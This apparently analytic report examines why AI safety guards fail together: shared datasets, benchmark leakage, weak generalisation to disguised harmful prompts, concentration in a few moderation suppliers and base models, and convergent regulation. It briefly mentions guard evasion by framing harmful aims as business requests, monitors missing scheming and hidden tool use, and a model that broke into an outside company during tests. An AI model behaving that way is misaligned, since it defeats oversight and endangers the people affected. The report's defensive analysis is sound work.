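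Developers often split one collection into training and test sets. *ADTGuard* (2026) describes a set of 9,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, in which a single model wrote every answer. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) trains a guard on more than 55 public datasets and keeps training and test examples separate when both come from the same dataset. Such a split stops a guard from memorizing the test, but both parts still come from the same list of harms, the same writers and the same labellers, so a high score is little evidence of how the guard handles harms outside the list.

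### The datasets that recur

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets. Of the 59 that appeared in 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from older datasets, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. A dataset with a new name may therefore contain old requests. For example, *TRACE* (Wu, Chen et al., 2026) took all the prompts for a new test set from two public collections, S-Eval and WildChat. The QHarm dataset comes entirely from data that Anthropic released in 2022.

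Two other early sets are AdvBench, with 520 harmful instructions, and HarmBench, with 510 harmful behaviours. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that more than 5,700 papers cite these two sets or their main derivatives, which include JailbreakBench. Many of those papers may only mention the datasets, but some use them for both safety training and testing. For example, *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) describes a safety-training method that draws its harmful requests from sets including AdvBench and HarmBench, and also uses both sets to test the method.

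Guard models more often rely on three larger collections. BeaverTails contains questions and answers that people labelled under 14 categories of harm. WildGuardMix, from the Allen Institute for AI, has 92,000 labelled examples, and NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 has about 34,000. The table combines details from the Qwen3Guard report, *Opir* (2026), *ExpGuard* (2026), *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) and *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026).

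| Guard model | Developer | Training data | Public tests include |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | WildGuardMix | Test part of WildGuardMix, HarmBench, BeaverTails |
| Aegis guard models | NVIDIA | Aegis | Aegis |
| Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | NVIDIA | Partly Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | HiveTraceLab | Existing moderation sets, translations and its own data | Aegis 2.0, ToxicChat |
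| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba | 1.19 million examples, many of them model-written | Test part of WildGuardMix, Aegis 2.0, HarmBench, BeaverTails |

Guards from different organizations also share some training data. *Opir* reports that ServiceNow's AprielGuard was trained partly on WildGuardMix, so it shares that source with another organization's guard.

The tests overlap more than the training data does. Qwen3Guard's developers took most of their English tests from WildGuard's. A year later, *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reported results on the same seven test sets for requests and the same six for answers. Developers who use these scores to choose between designs will tend to favour whatever does well on the same examples, even if they train on different data.

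There is less evidence that developers of general-purpose models share a common test. Röttger and colleagues looked at 29 leading models in July 2024. Developers reported safety results for 16 of them and used private data for 11 of those. Only 14 open datasets appeared in the 29 release documents, six of them just once. The private datasets may overlap, but outsiders can't check.

### Repetition, languages and missing harms

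Many of the requests in AdvBench are near-duplicates. Golchin and Wetter compared the requests with each other and found that over 45% had a near-identical partner at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates, 16% at the 0.85 threshold, but the matching mathematics sample had only 3.5%. *HarmBench* (2024) had earlier counted just 58 distinct behaviours in AdvBench.

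Duplicates make a perfect score less informative. If a model refuses all 520 AdvBench requests and each is an independent test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for requests of that kind is 1 in 174. If the set amounts to only 58 independent tests, the limit is 1 in 20. The correct limit is probably somewhere in between, since a model can refuse one wording of a request and answer another.

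Röttger and colleagues also found that 113 of the 144 open datasets were in English only, and that the one with the most languages, 106, relied on machine translation. Translation helps a guard detect a known harm in another language, but it can't add harms specific to the places where people speak it.

Röttger and colleagues also found very few datasets of natural conversations between users and models. The growing number of jailbreak datasets (collections of attempts to get around a model's safety training) may represent skilled attackers well, but they don't represent vulnerable people who come to harm without meaning to misuse the model.

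Another omission is the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer, which can contain dangerous instructions even if the final answer is a refusal. None of the eight established test sets that Wu and colleagues compared covers it. When they tested 18 guard models, the average F1 score was 66 on reasoning, 71 on final answers and 76 on requests. F1 is high only when a guard catches most harmful items and raises few false alarms. Fourteen of the 18 guards did best on requests and worst on reasoning. One would expect this if their developers had all prepared for the same tests, but reasoning may also just be harder to judge.

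### Guard models on unfamiliar requests

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The new prompts mostly presented harmful aims as ordinary business or research. Qwen3Guard was the most accurate model on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy on the new ones was only 33.8%.

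These figures need adjusting because the public group included 500 harmless conversations, while all but ten of the new prompts were harmful. A guard that approves nearly everything would therefore seem to get much worse on the new prompts. Young's published totals allow an estimate of accuracy on harmful prompts alone, assuming that each guard correctly allowed the ten harmless new prompts.

| Guard model | All prompts: public | All prompts: new | Harmful only: public | Harmful only: new |
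|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91% | 34% | 91% | 29% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87% | 41% | 85% | 37% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56% | 50% | 51% | 46% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51% | 25% | 22% | 19% |

If a guard wrongly blocked some of the ten, its figure in the last column would be up to seven points higher. Llama Guard's apparent drop of 26 points almost disappears, but the drops for Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are real and very large.

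One possible reason is that the public prompts, or close copies, leaked into the guards' training data. Another is that the training data covered too narrow a range of harms and disguises. Leakage inflates a guard's public score but doesn't make the guard any worse against real attacks. Narrow training data weakens the guard itself, and guards from developers who use the same data may all share that weakness.

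Young acknowledges that his test can't separate the two, because the new prompts were both unpublished and different in style. Some were also debatable, such as one in which the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to access the vendor database. A guard with no other context might reasonably allow that request.

Oblakov and colleagues looked for leakage by comparing their guard's training data with the tests. At least 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 test requests overlapped with the training data, as did at least 3.2% of ToxicChat, a set of real user conversations. They also flagged NVIDIA's Nemotron guard, whose training data overlaps with the Aegis 2.0 test. That guard had the best score on the test's requests, but the next best was close behind (0.87 to 0.86). Leakage may therefore have helped it little, unless its rivals had seen the test too. The overlap counts are minimums because Oblakov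 and colleagues did not look for translated copies. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on language models, cites experiments in which altered copies of test questions raised scores almost as much as clean data on the same subject.

A detector's score can also drop, without any leakage, because the new benchmark tests for something the detector wasn't built to catch. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector from the security company ProtectAI had an F1 of 1.000 on a test that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on JailbreakBench, and treats this as evidence of memorization. The detector's narrow purpose explains the zero at least as well. ProtectAI built it to catch prompt injections, which are instructions meant to take control of a model, whereas JailbreakBench consists mostly of direct requests for harmful content. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) found that the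 same detector caught none of the plain harmful requests in a different collection.

Fomin's main experiment reduces the role of leakage by testing classifiers on whole datasets left out of training. He trained the classifiers on the internal activity of language models, using 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. When tested on examples from the datasets used in training, a classifier almost always ranked a random attack above a random harmless prompt (99.6% of the time for one model). When he left out each dataset in turn and tested on it, this fell to 91.2%, and to 82.9% for the weakest of four models. A classifier that caught 91% of AdvBench without training on it caught only 43% of HarmBench.

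The classifiers may have learned to recognize datasets instead of attacks, which could explain part of the drop. Fomin could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy, and 11 of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognizing one of those was enough to label the prompt. He does not claim that these shortcuts caused the whole drop, since removing 14 of the shortcuts barely changed the results.

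Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the best test of narrow harm categories in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*. They trained their own guards on 85,164 conversations, with requests from Anthropic's early data, excluded seven kinds of failure, and checked samples of the data for leaks. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, the guard caught 90.8% of harmful conversations of the familiar kinds but an average of 38.8% across the seven excluded kinds.

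Results varied widely around that average. The guard caught 82.7% of conversations in which an assistant tried to control the user, but none of those in which the assistant supplied insecure code. Training five guards on the same data and flagging any conversation that at least one of them flagged didn't help, because their scores were highly correlated. The average was 37.1%. A company that stacks several guards trained on the same data may see just as little benefit.

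More varied data helped only sometimes. Feng and colleagues trained a guard on six of the excluded failures and tested it on the seventh. When the seventh was scheming or hidden tool use, this guard did much better than guards trained on only one of the six. For most of the other failures, there was little difference. Commercial guards are trained on much broader data than the guards in this experiment, so their average on new harms could well be higher than 38.8%.

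### Data that models write and label

Röttger and colleagues found that language models had written all the prompts in 21 of the 102 datasets released since 2023. The model used was most often a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Dataset creators also increasingly use models to label what is harmful. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that people and a group of language models shared the labelling for Aegis 2.0. Wu and colleagues labelled items by a majority vote of three Chinese models, and people relabelled an item only when no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its verdict.

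One developer's judgement can affect later safety evaluations in this way. Qwen models labelled much of Qwen3Guard's training data, and another Qwen model then corrected the labels. *The Forgotten Shield* (2026) uses Qwen3Guard to judge the safety of medical AI models. If the original Qwen models wrongly considered some kind of medical advice safe, Qwen3Guard could learn the mistake and give developers a good safety score for a medical model that offers such advice.

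Qwen3Guard's developers compared the models' labels with a small set of human labels and found an F1 score above 0.9. This suggests the labels are accurate on average, but it doesn't show whether the remaining errors are scattered or concentrated in a few subjects. Scattered errors would do little harm, but concentrated ones would have much the same effect as leaving those subjects out of a shared threat model, and a vote among related models might not remove them.

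### Whether shared data causes shared misses

None of these audits tested whether developers who share a dataset miss the same real attacks. Young found 291 prompts, out of 1,445, that at least seven of the ten guards misjudged, so the guards' errors overlap. But some of those prompts would be hard for any guard, and developers often don't publish their full training data, so nobody can tell how much of the overlap comes from shared data.

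A direct test would record which guards missed each of a set of attacks from real use, then compare pairs of guards that shared training data with pairs that did not. The pairs would need to be similar in other ways, such as their base model and the guards' individual failure rates. An experimenter could also train new guards from one base model, giving some pairs the same public dataset and others separate datasets of the same size and quality. The separate datasets would provide the decoupling recommended on the basis of the probability models, and any difference in joint misses would be due to the data.

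### Shared, private and rotating tests

Shared datasets are useful because, without a common test, a customer can't tell whether one company's guard is better than another's. Röttger and colleagues want more standardized, open evaluation for this reason. Participants at a workshop summarized by CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, also wanted more openness about red teaming and more agreement on good practice.

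Public data also lets small developers build safeguards they could not afford to build from scratch. HiveTraceLab used existing datasets alongside its own to train a guard small enough to run cheaply, and the guard ranked third of 35 in the company's own comparison. A common test could also raise the minimum standard, because the developers of 13 of the 29 models that Röttger and colleagues examined had reported no safety results. As the probability models showed, a developer who drops a shared test set without replacing it can end up with more joint failures.

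Private tests prevent leakage, but most of these advantages disappear if each developer writes its own. The HiveTraceLab comparison used 16 groups of public tests and three of the company's own. Without those three, the company's guard fell from third place to fifth. CSET also points out that red teaming reflects the developer's own predictions about harm, so a private test can have the same blind spots as the safeguard. Developers do have good reasons for secrecy, including that details of a test could help attackers.

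Oblakov and colleagues also used a stricter private test. They set aside 156 attacks and 156 answers before development began and used them only once, after the guard was final. This protects against tuning the guard to the test, though the same team wrote both the guard and the test.

Rotating tests replace old questions with new ones. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) provides some evidence that this reduces leakage. Three leading models tried to fill in a hidden option in multiple-choice questions, which is easier for a model that has memorized the question. They succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on established tests. The questions were about finance and machine learning, but there is no obvious reason harmful requests would differ.

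New questions don't broaden a test's categories if their writers work from the old list of harms. Feng and colleagues' guard would have done just as badly on insecure code even if they had rewritten every familiar request each month. A better test would keep a public part for comparison and add a private part written by outsiders who had not seen the developers' lists. An auditor could run every company's guard on both parts and report the gap between its performance on known and new attacks, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends.

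After each round, the auditor could publish the private questions so that small developers could train on them. Many companies' guards would then be trained on the same new data, so the next round would need different writers as well as different questions. Scores from different rounds would not be directly comparable, but the auditor could run a few unchanged guards in every round to measure whether the test had become harder.

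## Records of reliance on a few moderation services and base models

Different companies' safeguards can also come from the same supplier. A firm that adds a chatbot to its app usually gets the underlying model from an AI developer. It can get safeguards without building any by sending messages to a moderation API, running an open guard model on its own computers, or relying on filters that come with the model.

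### Where companies get their safeguards

OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, describes a free moderation API that scores each message in 13 categories of harm, including harassment, self-harm and advice on committing crimes. A company using the API decides which scores should block a message or alert a human reviewer. If an app displays an answer while the model is still writing it, the scores arrive only once the answer is complete, so a user may read something harmful before the app can hide it.

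OpenAI built its current moderation model on GPT-4o and released it in September 2024, according to the company's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that customers who set their own thresholds may have to adjust them. One upgrade can therefore change what many apps block.

Using filters that come with a model takes less work than adding separate ones. Microsoft sells models from several developers on its Foundry platform, and its Azure AI Content Safety classifiers check requests to and answers from all of them except audio models. Customers need Microsoft's approval to turn these filters off, so a customer who replaces one developer's model with another's on Foundry keeps the same filters. Microsoft trained and tested its filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in eight languages, which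 don't include Hindi or Arabic, and warns that quality may vary in others. Customers who serve speakers of Hindi or Arabic may therefore all have the same weakness.

Google, by contrast, leaves the adjustable filters for its Gemini models off unless the customer turns them on, because it considers the models safe enough without them, according to its *Safety settings* page. It always blocks a few core harms, such as content that endangers children. Beyond those blocks, a company that keeps the defaults relies mainly on Gemini's own training. Google also offers Model Armor, a separate service that screens requests and answers. According to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*, it also works for apps on other companies' clouds.

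A safeguard may carry one company's brand but run on another company's service. UiPath, a business automation company, discloses in its *May 2026* (2026) release notes that the harmful-content filter it offers customers runs on Azure AI Content Safety. A company that uses UiPath's agents alongside models from Foundry might think it has two filter suppliers when it has one.

### The base models behind open guard models

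A company that downloads a guard model depends less on the supplier's servers, but the guard still inherits much from its base model. The table combines details from Wu and colleagues, *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), *AprielGuard* (2025) and *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026).

| Base model family | Developer of the base | Guard models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | Meta | Llama Guard 1 to 4, Nemotron Safety Guard |
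| Qwen | Alibaba | Qwen3Guard, PolyGuard-Qwen |
| Mistral | Mistral AI | WildGuard, Shieldstral |
| Gemma | Google | ShieldGemma |
| Granite | IBM | Granite Guardian |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | gpt-oss-safeguard |

Most of these developers build guards on their own models, so a company that uses Qwen as its chatbot and Qwen3Guard as its filter has two layers with much the same origin. Models that share a base probably make more similar errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), two AI judges trained in the same way from one Qwen model had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

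Instead of using a specialized guard model, a company can write its own policy and give it to a general-purpose model. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* compared the two approaches on posts from the social network Bluesky and found that the specialized guards did no better. Companies that use general-purpose models can each have a different policy, but they may still use the same few base models.

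### Usage figures and a concentration index

No public data show what share of companies uses each moderation service. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found no systematic research on the question. It cites figures of 500 million requests a day in 2021 for Google's Perspective API, which scores how "toxic" a comment is, and more than 200 million weekly users for ChatGPT, which used OpenAI's moderation service as its hate speech filter. The first figure counts requests and the second counts people, so they can't be turned into market shares. Shares are even harder to estimate for open guard models, because developers can't see how often people run a downloaded copy.

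There is some evidence that American companies use Chinese base models. In April 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, for building products on Chinese models (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). Airbnb uses Qwen in customer service and has explained that it is "fast and cheap", as quoted in a letter to the company from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026). In July the chairs wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. They acknowledged that startups and large technology firms may choose Chinese models with downloadable weights because these can be capable, cheaper and easier to customize (quoted in House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026). DoorDash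 gave lower-level work to Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Quartz (2026).

The chairs consider this a security risk, but their examples show adoption rather than safeguard failures, and they don't provide market shares. Adoption matters for safeguards because a company running a downloaded model on its own computers gets the model's refusal training but none of the filters or monitoring that the developer runs on its own service.

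If the shares were known, a concentration index could summarize them. Economists square each supplier's share and add the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

H is the probability that two customers picked at random have the same supplier. It is 1 if everyone uses one supplier and 0.25 if four suppliers have equal shares. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) reports that Microsoft Windows made up 94% of consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Squaring 0.94 gives 0.884, and the other 6% can add at most 0.004, so H for that market was between 0.88 and 0.89.

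For guard models, the only available shares come from counting products. The nine product lines in the table above have an H of (2² + 2² + 2² + 1 + 1 + 1)/9², or 0.19, about the same as five equally common base models. Counting every version and size separately raises H to 40/144, or 0.28. Of 12 versions that Wu and colleagues list, five use Llama, three Qwen, two Gemma, one Mistral and one gpt-oss. Neither number is a good measure of actual reliance, because one popular guard may have more users than all the others combined. If 90% of companies used guards built on Llama, H would be at least 0.81 however many other products existed.

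Counting brands that resell the same service separately makes the index, H, too low. Suppose four brands of filter have 25% of customers each. Counted by brand, H is 0.25. If two of the brands run on the same service, H counted by service is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25², or 0.375.

### Audits of several services on the same content

Changing or adding a supplier helps most when the two services make different mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that people who combine safeguards for language models have generally not measured whether the safeguards' mistakes differ. The best available comparison is the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, who sent the same four collections of posts, half of them hateful, to five services. The table shows the results for two collections. Civil Comments contains long comments with explicit hate, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on implicit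 hate, such as stereotypes expressed without slurs.

| Service | Explicit: hateful posts missed | Explicit: harmless posts flagged | Implicit: hateful posts missed | Implicit: harmless posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 8% | 25% | 13% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% | 58% | 22% | 50% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 26% | 17% | 53% | 9% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 28% | 20% | 42% | 32% |
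| Perspective API | 21% | 3% | 55% | 22% |

All five services missed a larger share of the implicit hate. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services relied heavily on words for groups of people, such as "gay" or "Muslim". As a result, the services tended to let coded insults through and to flag people arguing against hate or reclaiming a slur.

Other errors varied by service. In a sample of wrongly flagged posts, neutral sentences that named a group made up 27% of Microsoft's errors but 6% of Perspective's. In another collection, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 posts about Jewish people, although only 200 of them were hateful.

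Two services can share a type of error without missing the same posts, and the published results don't include the share of posts that both missed. OpenAI's service missed 53% of the hateful posts in SBIC, and Perspective missed 55%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 29%, but the true figure could be from 8% to 53%.

Some of the misses also result from the threshold the researchers chose. In a collection of mostly machine-written hate, Perspective gave a random hateful post a higher score than a random harmless one 83% of the time, yet it missed 75% of the hateful posts. A customer with a lower threshold would catch more of them but also get more false alarms. The audit dates from 2024, before OpenAI introduced its current moderation model, so the error rates may have changed.

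Moderation services may disagree because their policies differ, not because they have different blind spots. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) ran three moderation models on the same 258 conversations. OpenAI's model flagged 2% of the annotated material as unsafe and Google's ShieldGemma flagged 1%, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About 90% of what Llama Guard flagged was in a category for specialized advice, such as medical or legal guidance. Without that category, its rate would have been about 3%, close to the others. A company that added Llama Guard to a therapy app as a second layer would mostly gain a rule against giving advice, which is no use in that setting.

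### The closure of Perspective API

Depending on one service is also risky because the supplier can withdraw it. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017, and publishers including the New York Times used it to moderate readers' comments. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as the last day of service and rules out direct help with migration.

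Researchers also depended on Perspective API, partly because it was free. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of the 223 they sorted by purpose, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter training data.

Perspective's users had problems in common even before the closure. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a widely used set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way. The new scores changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to rerun old tests, although Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts.

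The clearest common-cause failure arises when developers use Perspective twice, first to remove toxic text from the training data and then to grade the finished model. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 for toxicity and the same insult in English 0.97. The filter would leave the Hindi insult in the training data, and the test would not flag the model's output if it repeated the insult. Hartmann and colleagues infer this problem from how people used the tool and have not measured how many errors got through this way.

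Some replacements for Perspective are related to it or to each other. The most widely used open alternative, Detoxify, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for public competitions. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes how OpenAI tested its own moderation model against Perspective as the baseline, partly on Jigsaw's data. Vettly's *Perspective API shutting down in 2026* advertises a replacement that runs on OpenAI's service. If many of Perspective's users move to OpenAI, directly or through a reseller, they will again depend on a free service that its owner can change or close.

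Switching moderation services takes work because they score content on different scales. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), which tested several of them, had to convert Azure's scores (0 to 7) and Model Armor's (0 to 3) to the 0-to-1 scale that OpenAI uses. A company that switches has to choose and test new thresholds. A company that downloads a guard model can avoid a forced switch by running the same version for years, but it then has to update the model itself for new slurs or attacks.

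### The software-monoculture argument

Two decades ago, Geer and other security experts made a similar argument about Microsoft Windows. They wrote that nearly all computers had the same vulnerabilities because nearly all ran Windows. Worms such as Slammer and Nimda spread quickly because the next computer very likely ran the same software. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that also works on the spares, so the remedy was to use different kinds of systems.

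Geer and colleagues did not expect customers to do this on their own. Microsoft had made its programs hard to separate from Windows, and people who needed to exchange Office files couldn't easily switch. The report proposed that no operating system should run on more than 50% of the computers in a critical industry or a government, which would keep H at or below 0.5.

The report was controversial from the start. It was published by a trade association that had warned about Microsoft during antitrust proceedings, though the association said the experts had reached their conclusions independently. eWeek (2006) reports that Geer lost his job at a security consultancy after the report appeared. Udell's *Monoculture on the Potomac* (2003) agreed that the Windows monoculture was a security risk but found the report unsatisfactory. Participants in a magazine debate that included Geer's *Monopoly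 Considered Harmful* (2003) disagreed about, among other things, whether software monocultures exist at all.

The main practical objection is that staff have to learn, configure and update every additional product, and each one can have flaws of its own. Some of the evidence in the 2003 report supports this objection, though it was not meant to. Microsoft was issuing a mandatory patch about every six days, which few users could keep up with, and the patch that would have stopped Slammer was six months old when the worm struck. An organization with two operating systems would have had two streams of patches to install.

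Splitting computers between two products doesn't reduce the average damage. Suppose each product has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in a given year, independently of the other. With one product, the chance of losing everything is 10%. With half the computers on each, that chance falls to 1%, but the chance of losing half is 18%. The expected loss is 10% of the computers either way. Using two products is worth the extra expense if losing everything is much more than twice as bad as losing half, which is plausible for a power grid or a hospital system. It is less worthwhile if an attacker can use one compromised computer to reach the rest, because a second product gives the attacker another way in.

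The analogy with AI safeguards is only partial. Unlike a worm, a trick for getting past a filter does not copy itself from app to app, although people can share it online. The supplier of a moderation API can also fix a flaw for every customer at once, whereas Windows users had to install each patch. But central updates can spread a mistake just as quickly, as in the CrowdStrike outage.

A company can also combine two filters, unlike two operating systems, by sending every message through both. This helps to the extent that the filters miss different requests. The company then has to pay for two services, deal with both sets of false alarms and trust a second supplier with its users' messages.

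## Comparisons of standards, codes and laws for AI safeguards

Developers that share no data or suppliers may still have to follow the same rules. How similar this makes their safeguards depends on what the rules specify. One law may prescribe a test, while another only requires each company to publish its own plan.

### What the rules require

The European Union has the most detailed rules. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Act's obligations for new models began on 2 August 2025. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

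Three US states have laws aimed mainly at large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using over 10²⁶ computing operations. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois's main duties begin a year later. These laws may not last, because Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that a presidential order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome.

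Technical standards are voluntary unless a contract or law requires them. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organization manages its AI. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) became the basis for a standard from ETSI, a European standards body.

The state entries in this table come from the legal texts: AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

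| Instrument | Named risks | Required tests | Who may test | Freedom left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and others the developer identifies | State-of-the-art tests for each risk, including open-ended ones and attacks on safeguards | Qualified staff and, with exceptions, independent outsiders | Which tests and safeguards to use, and how much risk is acceptable |
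| California SB 53 | Expert help with CBRN weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks or serious crimes, escape from control | Assessments of these risks, by any method | Anyone, but the developer must describe its use of outsiders | Almost everything, as long as it follows its own published framework |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California, but the framework must be detailed |
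| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly audit of compliance | Same as California, but the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer | Same as California |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No fixed list | Risk and impact assessments, and internal audits | The organization itself, with optional outside certification | Which risks matter and which controls to use |
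| UK code and ETSI standard | Attacks on AI systems, such as poisoned training data | Security tests before release | Developers and operators, preferably with independent testers | How to meet each principle |

### Methods, results and published plans

Rules that prescribe a method are the most obvious threat to diversity. The EU code has some. For example, it requires tests of a model's abilities to match the skill of the attackers the developer has in mind. It also suggests qualifications for testers, such as a relevant PhD or three years' experience, and describes 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. It doesn't prescribe particular tests, but a developer that has to use the "state of the art" will probably choose the same well-regarded tests as its competitors.

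Rules that specify a result rather than a method can still give every developer the same threat model. Under the EU code, developers must protect their models from theft by several kinds of attacker, including outside groups without state backing. The code defines such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. It lists security measures but accepts alternatives that achieve the same objectives, so two developers could build very different defences against the same assumed attackers.

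The state laws mostly require large developers to write a safety framework, publish it on their websites and follow it. The framework must cover subjects such as how the developer sets danger thresholds and uses outside assessors, but the developer decides what the thresholds are. Tests and safeguards can therefore vary widely between developers.

The state laws do much less to encourage variety in threat models, because all three define catastrophic risk in almost the same words. The risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of one of the kinds listed in the table. Harm spread over many small incidents, such as self-harm by thousands of users, falls outside the definition. The three states did not write their laws independently. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports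 that New York replaced much of its own text with California's, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely followed both.

An omission from this definition could last for years. California's technology department must review each year which models and companies the law covers, but not which risks. New York's regulator can recommend changes to any part of its state's law from 2028, and Illinois's regulator can do the same from 2029. Regulators may not learn of the gap from incident reports, since developers only have to report certain kinds of incidents. For example, a model could break into an outside company without causing injuries or a billion-dollar loss, as happened during tests in 2026. The developer would have to report this only if the model deceived the developer to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially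 higher risk of catastrophe.

The EU code guards against omissions better. Besides the four named risks, developers must look for others in five broad areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* describes this as wider than companies' existing practice.

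One exemption in the code could nevertheless carry an omission from one model to the next. A developer can skip outside testing for a risk if its new model is "similarly safe" to an older one, meaning that the new model scores no higher on simple benchmarks and raises no materially different scenario that the developer can foresee. If the developer overlooked a scenario for the old model, it may well overlook it again. If the older model was on the market before the code appeared, it need not have gone through the code's process.

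Management standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 do little to make safeguards alike, since each organization chooses its own controls. Safeguards could become more alike if auditors adopt a common test as evidence of compliance. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has already mapped its jailbreak benchmark to the activities and records that ISO/IEC 42001 requires.

### Compulsion, imitation and shared professions

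Laws are only one reason organizations become alike. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three ways this happens. Organizations conform when governments or others they depend on compel them to. They imitate organizations that seem successful when they are unsure what works. They also hire people with the same training and professional networks, who bring the same ideas of good practice.

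AI developers first wrote safety frameworks before any of these laws existed. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and Google followed in 2024. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice. The law made the industry's practice mandatory, and it also requires developers to explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices".

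Imitation and shared professions are harder to separate. METR, a nonprofit that also tests developers' models, published *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template that any company may copy. METR based it mainly on the EU code and partly on an earlier study of what existing frameworks had in common. A company that fills in the template is therefore both imitating its competitors and taking professional advice. Illinois's audits may strengthen the influence of shared professions, because auditors must have experience of working with specialists in frontier AI safety. Few people have that experience, so several developers may end up with the same auditors.

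Published comparisons show that developers' frameworks overlap but differ in some of the risks they cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the risks in the EU code. All five companies covered biological or chemical weapons, but they differed on manipulation. In April 2025, before the code came out, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger. Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September, two months after the code listed it. Meta, which refused to sign the code, limited its framework to cyberattacks and to chemical and biological weapons.

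This pattern is what one would expect if the code compelled Google to change, but Google attributed its new threshold to its own research on manipulation. Later versions of the same companies' frameworks would be a better test. If the code is causing the changes, developers that signed it should converge on its four risks faster than those that did not.

Developers can also use different methods under similar headings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) reports that how developers assess dangerous abilities varies, depending partly on their resources and on how they expect people to use the model. The forum is an industry body whose members may want to appear independent, but the differences are plausible.

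### A common scale for jailbreaks

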